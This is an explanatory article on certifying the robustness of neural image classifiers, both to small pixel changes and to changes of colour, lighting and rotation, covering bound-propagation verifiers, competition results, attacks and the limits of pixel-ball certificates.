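# Verifying that image classifiers withstand changes of colour, lighting and rotation

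## How a classifier is certified against small pixel changes

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Today it is almost always a neural network. Two pictures that differ only in brightness, or in a single pixel, may get different labels, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues note in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019). Testing can find such failures but cannot rule them out, because there are too many pictures to try. A handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 pictures. Verification instead uses a proof, called a robustness certificate, that covers every picture in a stated set.

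Most work on certificates considers the set of pictures in which each pixel may differ slightly from the original, independently of the others. This set is a poor model of changes in colour, lighting or viewing angle, where a few parameters change all the pixels together. But the verifiers for those changes were developed from the ones for pixel changes and still rely on the same bounds.

### Images, scores and margins

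A verifier treats an image as a vector x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. An MNIST digit is a list of 784 numbers. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, another standard collection, is a list of 3,072, because each of its 32 by 32 pixels has a red, green and blue value. The classifier passes this vector through a series of layers. A layer first applies an affine map, z = Wx + b, which forms weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of z, called a neuron. This function is most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z). The last layer has no ReLU and outputs one score f_j(x) for every class j, and the class with the highest score is the label.

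Suppose the original image x₀ gets the label c. The margin against another class j is f_c(x) − f_j(x). The label stays c as long as the margin is positive for every other class j.

Researchers measure how far an image x has moved from x₀ with a norm of the difference x − x₀. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes of all pixels, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one pixel. If three pixels change by 0.1, −0.2 and 0, the norms are 0.3, about 0.22 and 0.2. The pixel ball of radius ε is the set of all x with ‖x − x₀‖_p ≤ ε. For ℓ∞ this ball is a box, because each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others. Image files usually store 256 levels per pixel value, so one step is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Typical radii are only a few steps, and common ℓ∞ radii for CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255.

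Certifying the image then means proving, for every class j other than c, that

min over the pixel ball of [ f_c(x) − f_j(x) ] > 0.

Computing that minimum exactly is hard. For ReLU networks, finding the nearest misclassified image is an NP-complete problem. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that the exact solver Reluplex can take several hours for one example on a network with 300 neurons and five inputs. Faster verifiers instead compute a lower bound on the minimum margin. A bound above zero completes the proof, but a bound below zero is inconclusive.

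### Interval bounds

Singh and colleagues work through a network with two pixels and two classes, small enough to follow by hand. They let the pixels x₁ and x₂ range over [−1, 1], which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around (0, 0). The network computes

- p = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and q = max(0, x₁ − x₂),
- r = max(0, p + q) and s = max(0, p − q),
- f₁ = r + s + 1 and f₂ = s.

To check with the least computation whether class 1 has the higher score everywhere in the ball, we can carry an interval through each step. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie in [−2, 2], so p and q lie in [0, 2]. Then p + q lies in [0, 4] and p − q in [−2, 2], which puts r in [0, 4] and s in [0, 2]. The score f₁ therefore lies in [1, 7] and f₂ in [0, 2], so the margin f₁ − f₂ lies in [−1, 7]. Because the lower end is negative, this method gives no certificate.

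The true range of the margin is [1, 3], but the interval calculation doesn't recover it, for two reasons. One is that the final subtraction treats f₁ and f₂ as independent. Both scores contain s, which should cancel, but the calculation allows s to be 0 in one score and 2 in the other. Zhang and colleagues suggest folding the subtraction into the last layer, so that the verifier bounds the margin itself. Here the margin is r + 1, its interval becomes [1, 5], and certification succeeds.

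The other loss still affects the upper bound. An interval of [0, 4] for p + q assumes that p and q can both equal 2, which would require x₁ = 2. Intervals don't record that the two neurons share their inputs, and this information is lost again at every layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that interval bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but they obtain tight bounds by taking them into account when training the network.

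### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the pixels. The affine maps are no obstacle to this, and the ReLU is the only step that needs an approximation. Let l and u be the lowest and highest values that the input z of a ReLU can take. If l ≥ 0 the output is simply z, and if u ≤ 0 it is 0. Such a neuron is stable. If l < 0 < u the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

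αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with any slope α from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph on [l, u], and the lower line passes through the origin. CROWN (Zhang and colleagues) and DeepPoly (Singh and colleagues) are both built on this linear relaxation.

In the example, p and q both have l = −2 and u = 2. With α = 0 this gives 0 ≤ p ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0 ≤ q ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Adding the two upper lines cancels x₂ and gives p + q ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. The sum is also at least 0, so the third ReLU is stable, r equals p + q, and the margin lies in [1, 4]. Intervals gave an upper bound of 5, and the true maximum is 3. The remaining error comes from the gap between the upper lines and the ReLU. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, for example, both neurons output 1, while the upper lines give 1.5 for each.

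On a full-size network the procedure is the same. The verifier starts from the margin and replaces each neuron by one of its two lines, the choice depending on the sign of the neuron's weight, until only pixels remain. The result is a linear function a·x + b that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. Its minimum has a closed form,

a·x₀ + b − ε‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1,

so for an ℓ∞ ball the verifier subtracts ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. No optimisation solver is necessary. Zhang and colleagues put the cost at order m²n³ for m layers of n neurons, and they certified networks with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

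The choice of lower slope, α, can determine whether certification succeeds. Both papers set α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the lines and the ReLU. In the example the two areas are equal, and Singh and colleagues take 0, while the CROWN rule takes 1. With α = 1 the lower bound on p + q becomes 2x₁, which goes down to −2, so the third ReLU is now unstable. The same rule gives it slope 1 as well, and the lower bound on the margin drops from 1 to −1, which is too low to certify the classification. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) observes more generally that tighter lines at the neurons can produce looser bounds at the output. Newer verifiers therefore optimise α separately for each neuron.

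### Soundness, completeness and branch and bound

If one constant is changed so that f₂ = s + 3.5, class 2 wins everywhere, because its margin over class 1 is 2.5 − r and r never exceeds 2. But linear relaxation only shows that r is at most 3. The resulting lower bound on the margin is −0.5, so the method can't certify that class 2 always wins, even though it does.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies something false. Linear relaxation is sound because the real output of every ReLU lies between its two lines. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either certifies the property or finds a counterexample. Linear relaxation alone is not complete.

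Branch and bound removes relaxation error by splitting the problem into parts. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and treats the case where its input is negative separately from the case where it is not. That neuron's ReLU is linear in each part, so it has no relaxation error. In the altered example, the verifier can split on q first. Where x₁ − x₂ < 0, q is 0 and p is at most 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1, which is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and this part is finished. Where x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, q equals x₁ − x₂, but the bound on p + q is still 3 (at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1), so the verifier has to split again, on p. In the two resulting parts, p + q equals 2x₁ or x₁ − x₂. Neither can exceed 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 in both, and the proof is complete after three parts.

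The search ends when it finds an actual image with a negative margin, which is a counterexample, or when every part has a positive lower bound. *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which introduced the leading verifier's method for handling splits, guarantees an answer once the verifier has split all unstable neurons. But N ReLUs have up to 2^N on-off patterns, as *Learning to Split* (2025) points out, so much depends on which neuron the verifier splits first. Researchers keep proposing new rules for this choice, as in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026). In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) give the exponential growth in patterns as their reason for adding a sampling mode with weaker, probabilistic guarantees.

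A verifier can also split the ranges of the inputs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) found this highly effective on small problems with few inputs. It is impractical for an image with 3,072 pixel values, so verifiers for small pixel changes split neurons instead. A hue shift or a rotation has only one parameter, so splitting its range is an option again.

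### Certified radius and attack radius

To find the largest ε it can certify, a verifier runs a binary search, raising ε after each success and lowering it after each failure. The result is a lower bound on the true robust radius, the distance from x₀ to the nearest misclassified image. An attack searches for a misclassified image, usually by following the gradient of the scores, and can give an upper bound. If it finds one at distance d, the true radius is at most d, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

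The true value lies between the two numbers, and either can be far from it. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00169, against 0.00134 for Fast-Lin, the best earlier method of comparable speed. Both methods were applied to the same network, so the whole 26% gain came from tighter bounds. Because a larger certified radius can mean either a more robust classifier or just a better verifier, comparisons between classifiers should use the same verifier.

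The same lower and upper bounds can be calculated for a whole test set. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two CIFAR-10 networks at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For the first network, the verifier certified 66.04% of the 10,000 test images and ran out of time on 6.58%, so between 66.04% and 72.62% of the images are robust. For a wider version of the network, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%, so the robust share is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wider network may therefore be the more robust of the two, despite its lower certified accuracy.

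### The leading verifiers in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which the organisers run all verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first, ahead of NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

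α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, scoring 2,344.0 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track and settling 3,164 of 3,373 problems. It runs entirely on a graphics processor and uses CROWN's linear bounds with optimised slopes (the α in its name) and built-in constraints from neuron splits (the β). Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points, PyRAT third with 1,813.6 and NeuralSAT fourth with 1,725.5. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a newcomer, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the year before, the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.

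How large a network these tools can handle depends heavily on the problem. These are the results of α,β-CROWN on four image benchmarks from the report of Ladner and colleagues:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets on CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
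| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The VGG16 row is less impressive than it looks, because only some of its 18 problems allow changes to all 150,528 pixel values, while others allow changes to just a single pixel. The ResNet rows are better evidence of what is routine. These networks have a few million parameters, and most of their problems were settled within 100 seconds each, even though the proposers (the α,β-CROWN team itself) had removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify. Vision transformers contain nonlinear functions other than the ReLU, and more than a third of their problems remain open even for very small models.

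Verification tools sometimes give wrong answers, because even a method that is sound in theory can have bugs or rounding errors in its code. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, one from α,β-CROWN, and none from Vibecheck or PyRAT, but these counts include only detected errors. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But the proposers had filtered out nearly every image for which a counterexample could be found, so a false proof on that benchmark would probably go unnoticed.

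## Colour, lighting and rotation as functions of a few parameters

The simplest model of a brighter light adds the same amount to every pixel value. For an image of two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.2, brightness shifts ε from −0.1 to 0.1 produce the line segment from (0.4, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.3). The ℓ∞ pixel ball of radius 0.1 is a square around the original, so it also contains (0.6, 0.1), which no brightness shift can produce. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the segment is still one-dimensional, but the square becomes a box with 3,072 dimensions.

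Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give a general definition that covers both. A semantic perturbation is a function g(x, ε₁, …, ε_k) that takes an image x and k parameters and returns a changed image. Each parameter ε_i has a stated set of allowed values I_i, such as the angles from −30 to 30 degrees, and setting every parameter to zero returns the original. The perturbation set contains everything the function can produce:

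Ω(x) = { g(x, ε₁, …, ε_k) : ε_i in I_i for every i }.

The size of the change is the norm ‖(ε₁, …, ε_k)‖_p of the parameters, not of the pixel difference. A rotation by 3 degrees has size 3, and a shift of three pixels across and four down has ℓ2 size 5. Even a small parameter change can produce a large pixel difference. If a slight rotation moves a thin white stroke off a pixel, that pixel goes from 1 to 0, the largest ℓ∞ change possible. When the parameters have different units, such as an angle and a brightness shift, a single norm depends on their scaling, so it is clearer to state a separate interval for each.

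The condition for a certificate is the same as for a pixel ball, except that the minimum runs over the parameters:

min over all allowed ε of [ f_c(g(x, ε)) − f_j(g(x, ε)) ] > 0.

The pixel ball is the special case with one parameter per pixel value, where k is the length of x and g(x, ε) = x + ε. Hue, saturation, lightness and rotation angle need one parameter each, and brightness combined with contrast needs two.

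### Changes that a computer can check one by one

Some parameters take only whole-number values. A shift by whole pixels has two such parameters, the horizontal and vertical distances. A square patch covering part of the image has three, the two coordinates of its position and its side length. The perturbation set is then finite, and the simplest verifier runs the classifier on every image in it. This method is sound and complete, and it requires no bounds on the network.

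Mohapatra and colleagues did this for small classifiers of MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and German traffic signs. Over the test images, they report average ranges of 4.1 to 5.5 pixels of translation for MNIST, 2.8 to 4.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2.8 for the traffic signs. The average side length of the patch was about 11 pixels on MNIST and about 3 on the other two. Average run times were between 0.14 and 1.36 seconds. Combinations are harder to check, because an MNIST digit has about 784 possible shifts and about 22,000 possible patches, and checking every shift with every patch would take about 17 million images.

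Listing every case can also work for angles and brightness, if the program that changes the image rounds its results. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and pixel positions are whole numbers too, so many parameter values give exactly the same image. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents VeriVis, a tool based on this observation.

For rotation, VeriVis follows each pixel along its circle around the centre and assigns it to the nearest position on the pixel grid. The image changes only at angles where some pixel crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. Between two consecutive crossings it stays constant, and one test covers the whole interval. Pei and colleagues show that the number of distinct images grows at most with the square of the number of pixels. Their results for VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, on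 images of 224 by 224 pixels were:

| Change | Allowed range | Distinct images, at most | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 levels | 200 | 5.0 |
| Translation | −10 to 10 pixels | 400 | 8.6 |
| Contrast | factor 0.5 to 2 | 32,512 | 225.3 |
| Fixed patch | any position | 33,856 | 238.4 |
| Rotation | −2° to 2° | 95,496 | 714.5 |
| Scaling | factor 0.99 to 1.01 | 244,036 | 1,798.9 |
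| Shearing | −0.01 to 0.01 | 250,000 | 1,863.5 |

These times come from a laptop with one graphics card. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so the network's size and architecture affect only the time per image. Pei and colleagues also ran it on commercial image recognition services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but only for the changes that produce few distinct images. However, the ranges for the geometric changes are tiny, and adding a second parameter multiplies the number of distinct images.

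The tool found failures far more often than it verified images. Pei and colleagues tested MobileNet, a smaller ImageNet classifier, on 100,000 images under reflection, which produces only three new versions of each image. They verified 32.8% of the images, although the network's ordinary accuracy was 70.7%.

### Grids and continuous ranges

VeriVis can list the rotated versions of an image because it rounds each rotated position to the nearest pixel. Much image software interpolates instead, computing each new pixel as a weighted mix of neighbouring pixels. The weights change gradually with the angle, so every angle may give a slightly different image. Rounding the mixed values to 256 levels would make the set of rotated images finite again, but much larger. However, a classifier may receive the values unrounded.

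A grid attack tries many angles in order. Mohapatra and colleagues explain why finding no failure this way doesn't prove that the classifier is right at every angle. If someone tests a million evenly spaced angles from 0 to 90 degrees, the classifier may be right at 30° and at the next angle, 30.00009°, but wrong somewhere between them.

Experiments show that failures can appear in the middle of a range. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, plotted the angles that fool ImageNet classifiers and found that they often form several separate intervals, with correct answers in between. Pei and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in the brightness values that caused errors. Testing only the two ends of a range is therefore inadequate. Neither group reported a failure as narrow as a ten-thousandth of a degree, but a proof has to rule those out too.

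There is a good reply to the argument against grids, which is to add a bound on how fast the margin can change. Let m(ε) be the margin at parameter value ε, and suppose that it never changes by more than L per unit of ε. On a grid with spacing h that covers the range, every value lies within h/2 of a tested one, so

m(ε) ≥ (smallest margin on the grid) − Lh/2 for every ε in the range.

If the right-hand side is positive, checking the grid proves that the classifier is robust over the whole range. For example, if the smallest margin on the grid is 2 and L is 100 per degree, a spacing just under 0.04° is enough, and about 1,500 images cover the range from −30° to 30°. Two such parameters would require about 1,500², or 2.25 million, images.

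*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proves that rotation, translation and scaling with bilinear interpolation (a mix of the four nearest pixels) have a bounded rate of change in each parameter. If the network's rate of change is also bounded, then so is the margin's. A usable bound L is hard to find, because computing the smallest valid value for a network is NP-hard, and a proven but loose value requires a proportionally finer grid.

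Their tool, GeoRobust, estimates the rate instead. It tests the centre of the parameter range, cuts the range into thirds, and keeps dividing the parts that look most likely to contain the lowest margin. It takes the steepest slope between tested points as its estimate of L. GeoRobust finds bad combinations of rotation, scaling and translation for a large ImageNet network within seconds. Wang and colleagues used it to compare 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that those with more parameters tended to be more robust. But the lower bound it reports after a limited number of tests is only as good as its estimate of L, and it would miss a narrow dip between tested points, just as a grid would. A certificate needs either a proven value of L or bounds that hold for every value in an interval, such as those from linear relaxation.

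### Attacks that use colour and rotation

Grids and random trials are nonetheless good at exposing failures, as two early studies showed.

In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) changed the colours of CIFAR-10 photographs by shifting each pixel's hue (its position on the colour wheel) and saturation (its colourfulness), while leaving its value (its brightness) unchanged. Every pixel in an image received the same hue shift and the same saturation shift. For each image, Hosseini and Poovendran tried up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts. The hue could move anywhere on the wheel, while the limit on the saturation change started at zero and grew with each trial.

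The accuracy of a standard network, VGG16, fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. More than 14% of the images failed on the first trial, which changes only the hue. A network trained to withstand small ℓ∞ changes did little better, falling from 87.3% to 8.4%, so its robustness to small pixel changes did not carry over to colour. The late trials could turn an image almost grey or make its colours garish, and failures on such images contributed to the drop to 5.7%, along with failures on milder ones.

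Engstrom and colleagues combined rotations of up to 30 degrees with shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. Their grid had 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which gives 775 versions of each image. The accuracies below count an image as correct only if the classifier gets every version right, except in the "one random change" column.

| Standard classifier | Original images | One random change | Whole grid | Grid of rotations only |
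|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 45.0% |

The angles on this grid are 2 degrees apart, and a finer grid that included them could lower the figures but not raise them. Engstrom and colleagues also checked whether the classifiers failed only because rotation cuts off the corners of an image. They placed each image on a larger black canvas so that nothing was lost and retrained the networks on these images. Accuracy on the grid was still only 6.6% for CIFAR-10 and 15.4% for ImageNet.

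Gradient ascent worked badly for finding rotations and shifts that fool the classifier. On CIFAR-10 it left the accuracy at 62.7%, whereas picking the worst of ten random changes lowered it to 20.1%. The error as a function of angle and shift has many small peaks, and gradient ascent gets stuck on one of them. A failed gradient attack is therefore especially weak evidence that a classifier withstands rotation.

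Training on changed images improves accuracy on such images, though neither of the following results certifies a network's robustness. Hosseini and Poovendran raised accuracy under their attack to 69.1% by training on colour-shifted photographs. Engstrom and colleagues reached 82% on the CIFAR-10 grid and 56% on the ImageNet grid by training on the worst of ten random changes and taking a vote among the network's predictions for several rotated copies of each image.

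### Results on newer models

Classifiers have become better at withstanding some colour changes, but not all. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2018 hue and saturation attack on an ImageNet network trained to withstand small ℓ∞ changes. The attack succeeded on only 14.2% of 2,966 images, though this test was easier than the original because it used only clear images that the network classified correctly and with high confidence. A newer attack that recolours each region of an image separately succeeded on 92.2% of the same images, so the network was still very sensitive to colour when the attacker could vary more parameters.

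Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are also affected by changes of colour. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 of them on 493 pictures. Each picture had nine recoloured versions, made by shifting the hue of the whole image or of one region by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The questions did not concern colour, and a model passed a picture only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine versions. GPT-4o passed on 46.2% of the pictures, Gemini 2 Flash on 70.7% and InternVL2.5-78B, the best of the 32, on 86.2%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score to 69.9%.

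These scores combine errors caused by the hue shifts with ordinary errors, because a model that gets the original image wrong also fails. On the other hand, three hue shifts are a very coarse grid, and a search over the whole colour wheel would probably find more errors. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models.

The recent evidence on rotation is more limited. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether vision-language models could identify the orientation of a picture turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and only the stronger ones recognised upside-down images. This measures whether a model notices a rotation, not whether it gives the same label despite it. A thesis, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), reports that descriptions by Google's Gemma-3 became unstable when the picture was rotated and that further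 training on rotated images corrected this. Its ratings are qualitative, so it can't replace a search like that of Engstrom and colleagues.

### Does the correct label survive the change?

All of these tests and every certificate assume that the correct answer stays the same, because a verifier cannot check whether a person would agree with the classifier.

Fazlija and colleagues formally state the assumption that the label people most often give the changed image must match the one they most often give the original. They treat this as separate from whether people can see that the image has been altered. On a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), their volunteers gave hue-shifted pictures an average of −1.06 and real ones 0.92. The alteration was usually visible, but people can still recognise a lizard in a visibly altered picture.

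Hosseini and Poovendran defend the assumption for colour with evidence that people name objects by shape more than by other features. They therefore allow any change of hue, which is plausible for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include trucks, frogs and ships. *ColorFool* (2019), by contrast, changes colours only in chosen regions and within ranges that still look natural. Engstrom and colleagues likewise limited rotations to 30 degrees so that the images would stay visually similar, while conceding that similarity has no precise definition.

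Almost any change can break the assumption that the correct label stays the same if its range is wide enough. A large brightness shift turns the whole picture white, and a patch as wide as the image hides everything. Rotation can turn one valid digit into another, since a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees becomes a 9. A valid certificate for that 6 over all angles therefore proves that the classifier mislabels the resulting 9 as a 6.

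The conflict begins well before 180 degrees. Suppose a 9 in the test set is exactly an upside-down copy of a 6. Turning the 6 by 90 degrees clockwise gives the same picture as turning the 9 by 90 degrees anticlockwise, and the classifier can give that picture only one label, so the two digits can't both be correctly certified up to 90 degrees. In general, if two images with different labels differ by a rotation of d degrees, they can't both be correctly certified up to d/2. Real handwritten digits match only approximately, but when verification fails at such angles, the cause may be a badly chosen range, which a better classifier would not fix.

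A hue shift can turn a red traffic light into a yellow or green one. On the colour wheel, pure red is at 0 degrees, yellow at 60 and green at 120. Certificates for a red and a yellow lamp contradict each other once they cover shifts of 30 degrees in either direction, because both then include a lamp with a hue of 30 degrees. For red and green, this happens at 60 degrees. If the whole signal is visible, the position of the lit lamp is a second clue, but a close-up of one lamp shows only its colour.

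Test designers deal with this by choosing their cases. *RotBench* excludes images that look alike in different orientations, and Liang and colleagues used only questions whose answers don't depend on colour. Similarly, people certifying a classifier can set the allowed range separately for each task and, if necessary, for each class. Mohapatra and colleagues certified one small classifier of German traffic signs over a hue range that averaged about 139 degrees. That is a strength for signs that drivers recognise by shape and symbol, but for a red traffic light, a certificate of that width would prove that the classifier also calls a green light red.

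## What is lost when the change is replaced by a pixel ball

A verifier built for pixel balls can certify a brightness change or a rotation without modification, given a ball large enough to contain every image the change can produce. But the classifier may well fail on images in the ball that the change can't produce.

### Naive and weighted conversion

Mohapatra and colleagues used this replacement as the baseline for their own method. For a given parameter range, such as brightness shifts from −0.1 to 0.1, it works as follows:

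1. For each pixel, find the lowest and highest value it takes as the parameter runs over its range.
2. Either use the largest change in any pixel as the radius of one ℓ∞ ball (naive conversion), or keep a separate interval for every pixel, which gives a box with sides of different lengths (weighted conversion).
3. Run an ordinary verifier on the ball or the box.
4. Repeat this in a binary search for the largest parameter range that passes.

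Both conversions are sound as long as the intervals in step 1 are true bounds. The perturbation set lies inside the box and the box lies inside the ball, so a proof for either the box or the ball covers every image in the perturbation set. Both conversions lose precision, however. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, explain that a box discards the dependencies between pixels and so may produce spurious counterexamples, which are images in the box that the classifier gets wrong but that no value of the parameter would generate.

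Suppose an image has two pixels, (0.6, 0.5), and the classifier's margin is x₁ − x₂, which is 0.1 here. A brightness shift b adds the same amount to both pixels, so the margin stays at 0.1 for every b in [−0.2, 0.2]. But the ball of radius 0.2 also contains (0.4, 0.7), where one pixel is darker and the other brighter, and the margin there is −0.3. A verifier can only certify balls of radius below 0.05, although the classifier withstands any brightness shift smaller than 0.5. At a shift of 0.5, both pixels reach the maximum value of 1 and the margin vanishes.

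Weighted conversion doesn't help here, because brightness changes both pixels equally. It helps a little with contrast, which multiplies each pixel by 1 + c. If c runs from −0.1 to 0.1, the pixels change by up to 0.06 and 0.05. Naive conversion allows 0.06 for both. The limits for this classifier are:

| Change | Naive conversion | Weighted conversion | True limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift b | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
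| Contrast change c | 0.083 | 0.091 | 1 |

The two conversions differ more when a change affects pixels unevenly. A hue shift leaves grey pixels unchanged and changes vivid ones a lot, so in naive conversion a single vivid pixel sets the radius for the whole picture. Rotation is worse, because moving a thin stroke can change a pixel by 1. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 contains every possible image, so naive conversion then fails for any classifier that uses more than one label. Weighted conversion keeps the plain background fixed, but every pixel that the stroke leaves or enters may vary independently, so the box includes pictures in which much of the stroke is missing.

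### How the loss depends on the weights

The two-pixel calculation extends to any linear margin. Let m be the margin at the original image and w_i the weight of pixel i, so that changing each pixel by δ_i gives a margin of m + Σ w_i δ_i. In a ball of radius ε, the worst image moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the margin, for a total loss of ε Σ|w_i|. A brightness shift moves all the pixels by the same b and changes the margin by b Σ w_i. Leaving aside clipping at 0 and 1, the classifier's label is therefore safe for

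- every image in the ball if ε < m / Σ|w_i|,
- every brightness shift if |b| < m / |Σ w_i|.

Naive conversion thus understates the brightness range by a factor of Σ|w_i| / |Σ w_i|. If all the weights have the same sign, the factor is 1 and nothing is lost, because a brightness shift produces the worst image in the ball. The factor grows as the positive and negative weights cancel more. In the two-pixel example they cancel completely, and only clipping limits the true range.

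Suppose a coin toss sets each of n weights to +1 or −1. Then Σ|w_i| is n, while Σ w_i is typically about √n away from zero, so the factor between them is about √n. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the factor is roughly 55.

This is only an illustration, because the weights of a trained classifier are correlated. A classifier that relied on overall brightness would have a factor close to 1, and one that compared neighbouring pixels to find edges could have a factor well above 55. Real networks also aren't linear, but linear relaxation produces a linear lower bound on the margin, so the same loss occurs in that bound. The ball also contains a larger set of inputs, which makes more neurons unstable and their bounds looser earlier in the calculation.

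Other linear changes follow the same pattern. If a change moves pixel i by t·v_i, where t is the parameter, the limits on t are

- m / (max|v_i| · Σ|w_i|) with naive conversion,
- m / Σ|w_i v_i| with weighted conversion,
- m / |Σ w_i v_i| in truth.

For brightness, v_i is 1 for every pixel, and for contrast it is the pixel's own value. Weighted conversion corrects for pixels that move by different amounts, but it still takes absolute values before adding, so it also misses the cancellation between positive and negative terms. In experiments by Mohapatra and colleagues, both conversions certified only a small fraction of the colour ranges that better methods did.

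### How large the ball has to be

A uniform brightness shift of 0.1 is modest, about 25 of the 255 steps in an image file. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, its ℓ∞ size is 0.1 and its ℓ2 size is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. The ℓ2 size is so large because it combines the changes to all 3,072 pixel values.

Two recent papers show how large a pixel ball can currently be certified. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares training methods for ℓ∞ balls, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) does so for ℓ2 balls. The table lists the highest certified accuracy in these comparisons, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have a certificate. The last column gives the largest uniform brightness shift that fits in each ball, assuming ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels.

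| Images | Ball | Certified accuracy | Brightness shift that fits (steps of 1/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 93.98% | 76 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 65.08% | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 40.39% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.7% | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 55.8% | 1.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 22.4% | 0.7 |

For CIFAR-10, a brightness shift of 0.1 is about three times the larger ℓ∞ radius and 13 times the largest ℓ2 radius, when measured in the corresponding norm. The smallest ℓ2 ball is too small to include a brightness change of one step. Pixel balls also cover little hue change. The green value rises from 0 to 1 over the 60 degrees from pure red to pure yellow, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 covers a hue shift of less than 2 degrees for a picture with a pure red pixel.

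These figures also come from networks trained specifically to be certified. When Melis and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on networks trained only to resist attacks, it verified none of the first ten images within the limit of 1,000 seconds.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) draw the space of images schematically, with changes of hue and brightness inside the pixel ball and rotations outside it. With the radii above, only faint changes of hue and brightness keep a photograph inside the ball. Durand and colleagues accept that a large enough ball might also contain the rotated images, but object that the resulting bounds are too loose to prove anything.

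MNIST is the exception, because a certificate at radius 0.3 covers every brightness shift up to 0.3, a big change, and the best network in the comparison has such a certificate for 94% of the test digits. So naive conversion can succeed when the images are simple, the change is uniform and the network was trained for large balls.

### Balls that contain other classes

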